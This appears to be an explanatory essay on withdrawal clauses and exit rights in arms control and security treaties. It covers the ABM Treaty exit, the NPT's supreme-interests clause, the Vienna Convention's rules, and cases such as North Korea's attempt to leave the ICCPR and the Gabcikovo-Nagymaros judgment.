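# Withdrawal clauses, exit rights and the durability of security treaties

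## What it means to leave a treaty

A security treaty is a binding agreement under international law in which states limit their weapons or armed forces, or give one another the right to monitor those forces. Most of the well-known arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause, which sets out the grounds on which a state may leave and how much notice it must give the others. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties*, a 2012 chapter on treaty law, notes that scholars long overlooked these clauses and began studying them seriously only in the 2000s. The terms of exit affect which states join a treaty, how long it lasts and how far its members can rely on one another. People now proposing an international agreement to limit advanced AI also have to settle these terms.

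On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed it in 1972, giving up nationwide defences against each other's long-range missiles on the theory that neither would strike first if it could not defend itself against retaliation. The treaty had no end date, but Article XV allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The American ambassador in Moscow delivered the notice that morning, as Kellerhals reported for a US government news service. The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited the spread of weapons of mass destruction and of ballistic missiles as the extraordinary events. Putin (2001), in *Russian President Vladimir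 Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, conceded that the treaty gave each side the right to leave but called the decision a mistake. The treaty ended in June 2002.

This exit broke no rules, but one government's decision ended a treaty that two had made. In other cases, a state has left and the treaty has continued without it, or a state has claimed to have left temporarily and the other members have denied that it could. Everyday speech does not distinguish these cases, so the terms need some care.

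### Parties, exits and endings

A state usually signs a treaty first and later ratifies it, formally accepting it as binding, often after a vote in its parliament. Iran signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, in July 1968 and ratified it in February 1970, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. Nearly 180 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), but it has no parties in this sense, because it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it and several of them have not. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, which the press called "de-ratification". This differs from withdrawal because the CTBT was never in force, so Russia was never a party to it.

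A treaty with many members needs a depositary, the government or body that holds its official documents and receives notices under it. The depositary of the 1997 landmine convention is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, recounts how Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland deposited their instruments of withdrawal between 27 June and 20 August 2025, and how each deposit started a six-month notice period. The ABM Treaty had only two sides and did not need a depositary, so an ambassador gave notice of withdrawal by handing over a note.

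Withdrawal is one party's lawful departure from a treaty. Lawyers also call this "denunciation", mostly for treaties between two states. Termination ends the treaty for all its parties. Helfer explains that withdrawal from a treaty between two states also terminates it, because a treaty cannot continue with a single member. The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty therefore terminated that treaty. When a state leaves a treaty with many members, the treaty normally continues among the rest, but some treaties require a minimum number of parties. The 1952 convention on the political rights of women, for example, would lapse if departures left it with fewer than six.

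Under that definition a withdrawal must be lawful, so a state that simply stops complying has not withdrawn, and neither has one that announces its exit without meeting the treaty's conditions. According to Helfer, such an attempt has no legal effect, and the state remains a party, possibly one in breach. *Withdrawal from arms control treaties*, Ahlström's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, contrasts the first two governments to use a supreme-interests clause to leave an arms control treaty. The United States left the ABM Treaty because the missile defences it planned would have violated the treaty. North Korea invoked the similar clause in the NPT in 2003, after violating that treaty.

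Talk of leaving has no legal effect either. Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте* reports that in November 2026 the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee said members had drafted bills on leaving the NPT and could pass them at short notice. The foreign ministry's spokesman replied, according to the same report, that the leadership had taken no such decision and that Iran was meeting its obligations for as long as it remained a party. Iran's duties stay the same until it gives notice under the treaty.

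Suspension is a halt in performing a treaty's duties while the treaty itself remains in force. Ukraine claimed this in July 2025, when it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the landmine convention during its war with Russia. It had few other options because, as Abramson explains, the convention allows withdrawal only for countries that are not in an armed conflict. The other parties rejected the move at their meeting that December and affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) treats Ukraine as fully bound, and its production and use of new mines as violations. Human Rights Watch is not neutral, as a founding member of the campaign behind the convention, but the parties' own report supports it on this point. Oddly, Finland, which also borders Russia and wants landmines, could withdraw because it was at peace and may now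 lawfully acquire them, while Ukraine, the country under attack, may not.

A treaty expires when its agreed term runs out. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a term of ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments used the extension in 2021, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Neither side withdrew or had to give notice or a reason. Because expiry requires no decision, a government that would hesitate to announce a withdrawal can get much the same result by waiting.

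### Why drafters include an exit

States that want a treaty to last still include a way out, which looks like a contradiction. Ahlström frames the puzzle in legal terms. A binding agreement is supposed to end according to rules, not one party's wishes, but a withdrawal clause seems to let one party decide. He answers that the clause is part of what the parties agreed, so a state that uses it is still keeping the agreement. This settles whether withdrawal is lawful, but not why governments agree to such clauses.

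Helfer explains that governments negotiate without being sure how the other parties will behave, what new dangers will appear or what their own voters will want in twenty years. An exit clause insures them against a treaty that turns out badly, so more states should be willing to join. The American political scientist Harold Tobin made the same observation in 1933 about hesitant states that feared being caught by changed conditions. Members may also accept stricter limits if they know they can leave. Helfer adds that an exit clause lets a state in difficulty leave openly, when it might otherwise remain a member and cheat.

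A withdrawal clause lowers the value of every promise in the treaty, because each party knows that the others may leave. A government that has scrapped its weapons stands to lose most if they do. Even states that want to cooperate therefore have less reason to invest in compliance. A state can also use a credible threat of exit to win concessions without leaving. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural body, in the 1980s to press for changes in how they worked, and later rejoined both.

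An example with invented numbers shows the two effects together. States A and B each have factories that make a certain missile, and they consider a treaty under which both close them. Each gains 10 units while the treaty holds. Each also faces a 20 percent chance of a shock, such as a hostile neighbour starting to build the same missile. A state that suffers a shock loses 60 units if it stays in the treaty. For simplicity, the shocks never strike both states at once.

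If neither state may leave, A has an 80 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 20 percent chance of being hit by a shock and losing 60. It expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4 and refuses to sign. B faces the same odds and also refuses, so there is no treaty. If both states may withdraw, A can leave when the shock hits it and return to 0. When the shock hits B, B leaves and A loses 15, because A's factories are still shut while B's are reopening. The treaty holds in the remaining 60 percent of cases, so A expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 3 and signs. The right to withdraw therefore makes the treaty possible, although B's right to leave lowers A's expected gain from 8, which A would expect if only it could leave, to 3.

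Now suppose that leaving is so easy that B would also leave in a further 20 percent of cases, just because a new government dislikes the treaty. A now expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = −2, so there is again no treaty. A longer notice period might save the treaty. If the warning gives A time to reopen some factories and cuts its loss from 15 to 5, A expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 2.

The weakest assumption here is that a state with no right to leave will obey. A government facing a loss of 60 might well break the treaty instead, perhaps in secret, which would make the version with no exit less binding than it looks. If states mostly keep their promises, a strict withdrawal clause keeps them in the treaty; if they leave or cheat whenever the stakes are high enough, the clause mainly affects how much warning the others get. Helfer takes a middle position, expecting very loose clauses to invite self-serving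 exits and very strict ones either to deter states from joining or to produce violations when compliance turns out to be burdensome.

Drafters therefore focus on the conditions for leaving, such as how long the notice must be, whether the leaving state must give reasons, and whether it must stay for a minimum number of years. They can also provide flexibility in other ways. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* lists several, including reservations (by which a state joins but opts out of particular duties), amendment procedures and a limited term. It cites an older argument by the lawyer Richard Bilder that these devices partly replace one another, so a treaty with a short term or an easy exit needs the others less.

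Actual treaties follow this logic only loosely. In May 2002, three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended, the United States and Russia signed the Moscow Treaty, under which each would cut its deployed long-range warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. Each side chose which weapons to cut, and the treaty had no inspections of its own. Obligations that light left little to insure against, yet either side could leave without giving a reason on three months' notice, half the period in the ABM Treaty. In one random sample that Helfer cites, more than half of the security agreements had no exit clause at all.

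### Eight treaties and where they stand

The table lists the treaties in order of signature. *States Gather for 11th NPT Review Conference* (Kimball and Flatoff, 2026) gives the usual figure of 191 parties to the NPT. *The 2026 Review Conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear* (Hanson, 2026) gives the same total and places North Korea outside the treaty, along with India, Israel and Pakistan, though not every government accepts that North Korea's exit was valid. The landmine convention had 166 parties before the recent departures. Lebanon has since joined and five states have left, leaving the 162 that Human Rights Watch reports. The ABM Treaty is counted as having two parties, but the Soviet Union's collapse complicated the count, and Washington sent its withdrawal notice to Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus as well as Russia.

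| Treaty and year of signature | What it limits | Parties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons beyond five recognised nuclear states | 191 by the usual count | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles; one site for each side from 1974 | 2 | Ended in June 2002 on US withdrawal |
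| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Bans ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 2 | Ended in August 2019 on US withdrawal |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty, 1990 | Tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters in Europe | 30 at its height | Russia left in 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | No weapons; it opens each party's territory to unarmed observation flights | 34 at its height | In force without the United States (left 2020) and Russia (left 2021) |
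| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), 1996 | Bans all nuclear test explosions | None yet; nearly 180 ratifications | Not in force; Russia revoked its ratification in 2023 |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | Bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines | 162 | In force; five states left in 2025 and 2026 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads a side, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 2 | Expired in February 2026; no successor by mid-November |

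The last row could change soonest. The United States and Russia have had no nuclear arms control treaty in effect since New START expired, according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026). *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that President Trump wants a replacement that includes China, but that Beijing, which has far fewer warheads, considers this premature. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the three presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such an agreement doesn't limit any weapon and contains nothing a state could withdraw from.

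## The general law on leaving treaties

Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties, a state may leave a treaty only as the treaty itself or the Convention allows. A government therefore cannot leave merely because it finds a treaty burdensome. The Convention took effect on 27 January 1980, according to the British edition of its text (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980). The date matters because several of the best-known arms control treaties are older.

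### Leaving under the treaty, or under its silence

Under Article 54, a state may leave a treaty by following its exit clause, if it has one, or at any time if all the parties consent. Helfer notes that the parties can also waive the conditions in an exit clause, so they could release a member before its notice period ends. Consent is a realistic option in a treaty with two parties, but less so in one with 190, where any one of them can refuse. A state must also leave the whole treaty unless the text or the other parties allow a partial withdrawal (Article 44), so it cannot, for example, drop only its inspection duties without that permission.

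If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 applies. It bars a party from leaving on its own unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In either case, the party must give at least twelve months' notice.

The phrase "nature of the treaty" is vague because the drafters could not agree on anything more precise. Helfer traces the dispute through the International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that prepared the text. In 1957 Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice proposed a presumption against exit, with exceptions for alliances and commercial treaties. Sir Humphrey Waldock later drew up two lists for treaties without exit clauses. States could leave treaties of alliance or military cooperation, among others, while treaties of peace and disarmament would continue indefinitely. The lists divided the Commission and were left out of the final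 text. The vague wording creates uncertainty about leaving security agreements, since many of them have no exit clause.

Governments have not settled the question by their conduct either. In 1971 Senegal denounced two conventions on the law of the sea that had no exit clause, complaining that they favoured rich countries' fishing fleets. Britain refused to accept the denunciation as valid, replying that states could not leave these conventions unilaterally.

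### Breach and changed circumstances

A state that has no right to leave may still be able to end the treaty if another party has broken it. Article 60 requires a material breach, which means that the party either violated a provision essential to the treaty's purpose or repudiated the treaty in a way the Convention does not permit. A state that announces an exit with no legal basis may therefore commit a material breach and give the other parties a ground for ending the treaty.

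In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one entitles the other to terminate or suspend the treaty, in whole or in part. The United States invoked a Russian breach when it suspended the INF Treaty in 2019. In a treaty with more members, the other parties may terminate it over a material breach only by unanimous agreement. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.

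That remedy is of little use in disarmament. Suppose five states have agreed to destroy a type of missile and one secretly rebuilds it. Another member can't usefully suspend the ban towards the cheat alone, because any missiles it built in response would also threaten the other three. Article 60 therefore lets any party suspend the whole treaty for itself if one member's breach radically changes the position of all the others. A single state still may only suspend the treaty, not withdraw from it. Under Article 45, it can also lose the right to suspend if it knows of the breach and carries on as though nothing had happened.

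Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances. A state may leave on this ground only if the parties did not foresee the change, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the extent of the duties still to be performed. It may not invoke the article if the treaty fixes a boundary or if its own breach caused the change.

The condition that a change must transform the parties' duties is probably the hardest to meet for a security treaty. A neighbour's new missile programme may make a missile ban much more dangerous for its members, but the ban still requires the same things of them as when they signed. Governments nevertheless invoke the doctrine, as Russia has when suspending agreements with the United States.

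### Notice and objections

A state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties in writing of what it proposes to do and why (Articles 65 and 67). It must then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If no other party objects, it completes the exit with a formal instrument, normally signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. The state may revoke the notice at any time before the notice takes effect (Article 68).

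If another party objects to a state's withdrawal, the states must seek a peaceful solution through means such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they find none within twelve months, either side may ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation, in which a commission hears both sides and proposes a settlement that neither has to accept. The Convention gives the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, a compulsory role only in disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules (such as the ban on genocide) that no treaty may override. A court can rule on a dispute over breach or changed circumstances only if the parties have separately agreed to let it. The parties may therefore disagree indefinitely about whether a state has left.

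### What an exit leaves in place

Under Article 70, a withdrawing state no longer has to perform the treaty once its exit takes effect, but rights and obligations that have already arisen survive. A state that breached the treaty while it was a member remains responsible for the breach after it leaves. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, for example, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept its jurisdiction over complaints about what the government had done before the exit took effect. Helfer regards these rules as a deterrent to hasty exits.

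The claims that Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves after a state withdraws deter less in arms control, because they concern past conduct and the other parties mostly fear what the departing state will do next. A state that the treaty had barred from building a weapon may begin building it the day after it leaves.

Article 43 preserves any duty that also exists outside the treaty. These duties come mainly from customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding. Most governments regard the ban on using chemical weapons as custom, so a state that left the Chemical Weapons Convention still could not lawfully use them. But its duty to admit the convention's inspectors comes only from the treaty and would end. Custom generally covers the use of weapons better than the counting and inspection that arms control depends on.

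### A worked example: North Korea and the Covenant

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the two main UN human rights treaties, has no exit clause, but North Korea tried to leave it in August 1997. *Democratic People's Republic of Korea and the ICCPR* (Evatt 1998) recounts the attempt; Evatt was then a member of the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. On 21 August a UN sub-commission voted 13 to 9 for a resolution criticising North Korea's human rights record and urging it to submit a report that was almost ten years late. In a letter of withdrawal dated 23 August, North Korea called the resolution an attack on its sovereignty and claimed a right of self-defence, citing joint American and South Korean military exercises. It also promised to go on guaranteeing its citizens every right in the Covenant.

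Because the treaty had no exit clause, North Korea needed the consent of all of the roughly 140 other parties. The UN Secretary-General circulated the correspondence and took the view that North Korea could not leave without it. At least one party, Denmark, refused to consent.

Under Article 56, the UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 26 (61)* first considers whether the parties intended to allow withdrawal. The Covenant lets a state withdraw its acceptance of one complaints procedure, but has no such provision for the treaty as a whole. A separate protocol that the same negotiators drafted at the same time has an exit clause, and so does the convention on racial discrimination adopted a year earlier. Because the drafters plainly knew how to write an exit clause, the Committee concluded that they had left one out of the Covenant on purpose.

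The Committee reasoned that the Covenant is part of a permanent statement of universal rights and lacks the temporary character of treaties with an implied right to leave. It added that the rights belong to the people living in a territory, who keep them whatever their government does later.

The remaining grounds did not help North Korea either. It complained about a resolution, not another party's breach, and Article 60 does not permit suspension of provisions that protect individuals in humanitarian treaties anyway. Evatt briefly dismisses the argument from changed circumstances because the resolution had not altered what the Covenant required of North Korea. The government had also not given twelve months' notice. The United Nations' *Denunciation of the ICCPR by the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1997), its legal memorandum in reply, records that the government decided to withdraw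 on the same day it wrote the letter.

The attempt also failed in practice. According to Helfer, North Korea submitted its overdue report in 2000 and took part in the Committee's examination of it the next year, so it seems to have accepted that it was still a party. The Committee's opinions do not bind states, but the Netherlands' lawyers had reached the same conclusion. The Netherlands had considered leaving the Covenant because it was annoyed by two of the Committee's decisions in 1987, and it dropped the idea when its lawyers advised that it could not leave.

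Only part of this reasoning applies to security treaties. The argument from the drafters' choices would work for any treaty whose negotiators wrote exit clauses elsewhere, but the argument that the rights belong to the people would not, because governments owe arms control duties to each other. A state leaving a disarmament treaty with no exit clause would face the same presumption against withdrawal but have more room to contest it.

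### Hungary's five pleas

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks on the Danube, at Gabcikovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped its share of the work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia then began building a substitute on its own territory, known as Variant C. On 19 May 1992 Hungary gave notice that the treaty would end six days later, and that October Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river into Variant C. Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken Czechoslovakia's place, eventually agreed to put the dispute to the International Court of Justice.

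In its September 1997 judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)*, the International Court of Justice rejected each of Hungary's five grounds for terminating the project's treaty. The treaty had no exit clause, and the Court found that a treaty for a durable joint investment did not imply one.

Hungary first pleaded necessity, claiming that only breaking the treaty could protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The International Court of Justice held that necessity can excuse a state for not performing a treaty but cannot end the treaty, and that the duty to perform revives once the danger has passed. The Court had already found that Hungary could not meet the test, because the dangers were uncertain and mostly long-term, and Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, such as adding gravel to the riverbed and treating the water.

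Hungary also pleaded that performance had become impossible, because a joint investment compatible with the environment no longer existed. Article 61 covers only the permanent loss of something indispensable to the treaty. The Court answered that the treaty had provisions for adjusting the project to environmental needs, and that any impossibility came from Hungary's own failure to build. It also rejected Hungary's claim that new environmental law prevented performance, because the parties could apply the new standards through the same provisions.

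Hungary's plea of breach failed because Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river, five months after Hungary's notice of termination. Building the works before then was lawful. Hungary had in any case weakened its right to complain by breaking the treaty first.

The Court rejected Hungary's plea of changed circumstances, although the facts seemed strong. Communism had collapsed in both countries, both were moving to market economies, the project's expected profits had fallen and environmental science had advanced. The Court found that the political and economic systems of 1977 were not an essential basis of the parties' consent, because they were not closely enough tied to a treaty about energy, flood control and navigation. It also found that lower profits did not radically transform the parties' duties and that the new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen.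 It added that the stability of treaties requires that such pleas succeed "only in exceptional cases".

The end of communism in both countries was not enough, and it is hard to name a change that would be. But Hungary had a weak claim, because it had itself broken the treaty and the treaty included a way to adjust its terms. The political situation is much closer to the purpose of a security treaty, so a state might more easily show that the situation was an essential basis of its consent. It would still have to show that the change had transformed its duties and that the parties had not foreseen it, and arms control negotiators nearly always foresee military rivalry.

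Hungary's last argument was that the treaty had ended because both sides had repudiated it. The International Court of Justice agreed that both had broken the treaty but held that this did not end it, warning that otherwise a treaty the parties had carried out at great cost could lapse through mutual non-compliance. The Court ruled that the treaty remained in force, despite eight years of abandonment and the diversion of a river, and that the two countries had to negotiate over carrying it out and compensate each other.

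### States outside the Convention

The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it, and North Korea was not a party in 1997. Under Article 4, the Convention governs only treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. It therefore does not directly cover the NPT of 1968, the ABM Treaty of 1972 or the Danube treaty, even between states that have ratified the Convention. In all these cases, the Convention's rules apply only so far as they are also customary law.

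The International Court of Justice held that the Convention's rules on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances (Articles 60 to 62) codify custom in many respects, and it applied them to Hungary on that basis. The Court was more cautious about procedure. Hungary and Slovakia agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect custom, and the Court described them as containing principles based on a duty to act in good faith. It quoted its earlier view that the right length of notice varies from case to case and that the parties should settle it by negotiation. A state outside the Convention must therefore give notice and consult, but the Convention's fixed periods may not bind it.

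Article 56 is the least certain to be custom. The Human Rights Committee treated it as custom, but Helfer calls the question open and cites the legal scholar Mark Villiger, who doubts that the article reflected custom in 1969 but argues that it has since become custom. American practice does not fit the article's twelve-month notice rule well. The United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes over consular rights. The protocol had no exit clause, and the United States gave no notice period and apparently regarded its exit as immediate.

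## The supreme-interests clause

Governments usually write exit terms into arms control treaties instead of relying on general treaty law, and since 1963 most of the major treaties have used nearly the same sentence. It first appeared in the Partial Test Ban Treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Article IV lets a party leave if it "decides" that "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this treaty" have put its country's supreme interests in jeopardy (Hansard, 1963).

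### The bargain in Moscow

The American and British delegates came to Moscow in the summer of 1963 with a longer withdrawal clause. According to Shaker's (2016) history of the NPT negotiations, a party could leave if another party broke the treaty, if a state outside the treaty held tests that might endanger the party's security, or if someone set off an explosion that nobody could trace. A conference of the parties would examine the withdrawing state's reasons.

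The Soviet delegates at first opposed any withdrawal clause. They held that any state could disregard a treaty that went against its supreme interests, and they feared that writing the right down would imply it did not otherwise exist. The Americans needed a written right to get the treaty through the Senate, and President Kennedy later told senators that it protected American rights. The two sides compromised by describing withdrawal as something a party does "in exercising its national sovereignty". According to Adrian Fisher, one of the American negotiators, this let the United States point to a clear text and the Soviet Union point to an inherent right.

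The list of grounds caused a separate difficulty because China was close to its first nuclear test and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, wanted no hint that the clause referred to China, according to Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*. The Americans therefore suggested the general phrase about events related to the treaty's subject matter. "Supreme interests" replaced the earlier draft's "national security". The new wording may come from the Nassau agreement of December 1962, in which Britain promised to use certain forces to defend the Western alliance unless its government decided that supreme national interests were at stake.

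Some lawyers worried about the clause's words on sovereignty. *The Nuclear Test Ban Treaty and International Law* (Schwelb, 1964) records that the Indian writer Chandrasekhara Rao thought they might have far-reaching effects on withdrawal from treaties generally. Shaker plays this down, treating the words as part of a hasty political compromise with no bearing on other treaties. The presumption against exit in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention supports him.

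### What the NPT's negotiators added

The NPT keeps the 1963 clause and adds two duties. A withdrawing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties, and must state in its notice the extraordinary events on which it relies. The first American draft, of August 1965, included both duties, while the first Soviet draft copied the 1963 clause unchanged. An American delegate in Geneva, where a committee of eighteen nations negotiated the text, called the additions a further "brake on hasty withdrawal action" that left the basic right to withdraw intact. They would also give the other parties a chance to talk the state out of leaving.

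By 1968 the Soviet delegate was defending both duties. He argued that the other parties should hear the reasons from the withdrawing state itself, and that a government required to state them would first consider how world opinion would judge it.

Brazil objected that the Security Council exists to keep the peace and has no role in operating treaties. It added that some Council members might stay outside the NPT, so a withdrawing state could have to explain its decision to governments that had never joined. The Americans replied that any member of the Council may discuss a matter affecting international peace. Romania wanted to drop the statement of reasons because it thought the withdrawing state alone should decide what to put in its notice. Neither country's proposal won much support.

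George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, conclude that the negotiators wanted to inhibit withdrawals. In their view, a withdrawing state must give reasons so that the Security Council knows what is happening, and advance notice so that the Council has time to consult. If the withdrawal would threaten the peace, the Council may delay it, prevent it or set conditions for it. Bunn and Timerbaev add that the Council and the other parties may judge whether the reasons meet the treaty's standard.

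The negotiating record supports the first part of this argument better than the rest. Delegates in the 1960s talked about explanation, discussion and restraint, and the Americans said openly that the right to leave was unaffected. The Security Council's power to act against a threat to the peace comes from the UN Charter and doesn't depend on the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev were also writing two years after North Korea's exit and wanted the Council to respond to it.

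### What each phrase requires

The word "decides" makes the state's own decision the trigger, so the state does not have to prove anything before it gives notice. The events must, however, already "have jeopardized" its interests. Brazil proposed to let a state leave over circumstances that might arise later, and Nigeria over developments "likely to jeopardize" its interests. Poland's delegate objected that exits under Brazil's wording would rest on arbitrary hypotheses, and the text did not change. A government that fears a future danger can still claim that the prospect of it already puts the country in jeopardy.

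The phrase "extraordinary events" has no definition. Dean Rusk, the American Secretary of State, told the Senate in 1963 that neither side had wanted to fix exact boundaries. The example American officials gave most often was a violation by another party. A state facing a violation could instead use the general law on breach, but Shaker explains that the clause lets it avoid the Vienna Convention's elaborate procedures and, under the NPT, press the Security Council to correct the violation. Sweden suggested that a failure to act could also count, if a review conference showed that the nuclear powers had blatantly ignored their promise to disarm. The word "extraordinary" should at least exclude routine events. Bunn and Timerbaev make this argument against North Korea's complaint about American and South Korean military exercises, which had taken place many times before.

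**"Related to the subject matter"** requires some connection with what the treaty regulates but does not specify how close. Bunn and Timerbaev read it narrowly and find that military exercises without nuclear weapons have nothing to do with the spread of such weapons. Rusk read it more loosely in 1968, when he told senators that the dissolution of NATO could justify leaving the NPT, presumably because allies would lose American nuclear protection. The American lawyer Abram Chayes, whom Shaker cites, found it hard to imagine a government leaving the NPT for strictly nuclear reasons, because leaving would mean a wide change in its foreign policy. A government with a broader dispute can therefore usually find some part of it that concerns the treaty.

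"Supreme interests" requires more than ordinary disadvantage. Nigeria unsuccessfully proposed the weaker phrase "national interests". The interests must also be those of the withdrawing country, so a danger to an ally is not enough by itself. But a state could argue that the ally's safety is vital to its own, and the text does not rank interests.

**The statement of reasons** must name the events that the state "regards as" having jeopardized its interests, so it need only give the state's opinion. The state doesn't have to supply evidence or show how the events caused the danger, and a short, vague statement arguably complies. Ahlström found that the duty to explain did not moderate the conduct of the United States when it left the ABM Treaty or of North Korea when it left the NPT, and that both governments' arguments were unpersuasive.

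### The clause in seven treaties

*Article IX*, a commentary on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), notes how similar the exit clauses in these treaties are. They differ mainly in the reasons for withdrawal and the recipients of the notice.

| Treaty and year of signature | Exit clause | Must the state give reasons? | Whom must it notify? |
|---|---|---|---|
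| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Article IV | No | All other parties |
| NPT, 1968 | Article X | Yes | All other parties and the UN Security Council |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Article XV | Yes | The other party |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Article XIII | Yes | All other parties and the UN Security Council |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Article XV | Yes | The other party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Article XVI | Yes | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, the depositary and the UN Security Council |
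| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Article IX | Yes | All other parties, the treaty's Executive Council, the depositary and the UN Security Council |

Every treaty in the table after 1963 requires a withdrawing state to give its reasons. The ABM and INF treaties, between the two superpowers, gave no outside body a role in withdrawal. Bunn and Timerbaev rely on this to argue that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty is no guide to how the Security Council should treat a withdrawal from the NPT.

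### Is the withdrawing state the only judge?

U.S. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators in 1963, "We need answer to no tribunal", and added that no president would hesitate to withdraw if national security required it. At the NPT's 2005 review conference, the American delegation again called withdrawal a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev object that this contradicts what the United States said while negotiating the NPT. The contradiction is smaller than they suggest, because when the Americans introduced the new duties in 1965, they gave an assurance that the right itself was unaffected.

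The drafting history also favours the literal reading of "decides". In 1963 the negotiators dropped the conference that would have examined a state's reasons for withdrawing. Egypt later argued that withdrawal from the NPT should not be a matter of absolute discretion but should depend on a violation or on a state supplying nuclear weapons to another. Bunn and Timerbaev count this as support for the draft clause. Shaker describes Egypt as the non-aligned member keenest to narrow the grounds for withdrawal. His account seems better, because in 1968 Egypt was still complaining that an open door to withdrawal would deprive the treaty of its credibility. The treaty did not adopt the limits Egypt proposed.

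Schwelb considers Rusk's statement well founded for Article IV and agrees that each party interprets the clause for itself. But he insists that a state must decide in good faith, since the parties can't have meant to abandon the principle that states keep their treaties. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* (Cohn 1989), a note in a Michigan law journal, quotes Schwelb in arguing that the clause must have limits that fit general international law. Schwelb and Rusk therefore differ over whether a dishonest decision has any legal effect.

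Suppose a member of the Biological Weapons Convention gives notice that it will leave because a trading partner has imposed ruinous tariffs. On the literal reading, the member is free to leave once the notice period ends, as long as it decides that the tariffs are related to biological weapons. The strongest objection to this reading is that the requirement of a link to the convention's subject matter then limits nothing. A defender could reply that the requirement still influences honest governments and forces dishonest ones to put an embarrassing claim in writing. On Schwelb's reading, the state remains bound because no government could honestly believe that a tariff is related to biological weapons.

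Now suppose the notice cites a neighbour's build-up of tanks, and the government sincerely thinks that only biological weapons could deter an invasion. The convention does not cover tanks, but the government sees a connection between the build-up and the ban. A good-faith test would probably allow withdrawal, while the narrow test that Bunn and Timerbaev apply to North Korea would not. The good-faith test therefore excludes only pretexts, and proving a pretext means proving what the government really believed. A government with competent legal advice would also give a more plausible pretext than tariffs.

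A court is unlikely to decide whether a state has properly invoked the clause. Müllerson (2001), in *The ABM Treaty*, notes that the superpowers' arms control agreements have no impartial dispute settlement and argues that in principle they could not have any. The Partial Test Ban Treaty has none either. Schwelb notes that some of its parties have accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, which could hear their disputes on other points, but he does not say that this covers the exit clause. The other parties can refuse to recognise a withdrawal and keep treating the state as bound, but they can't make it comply.

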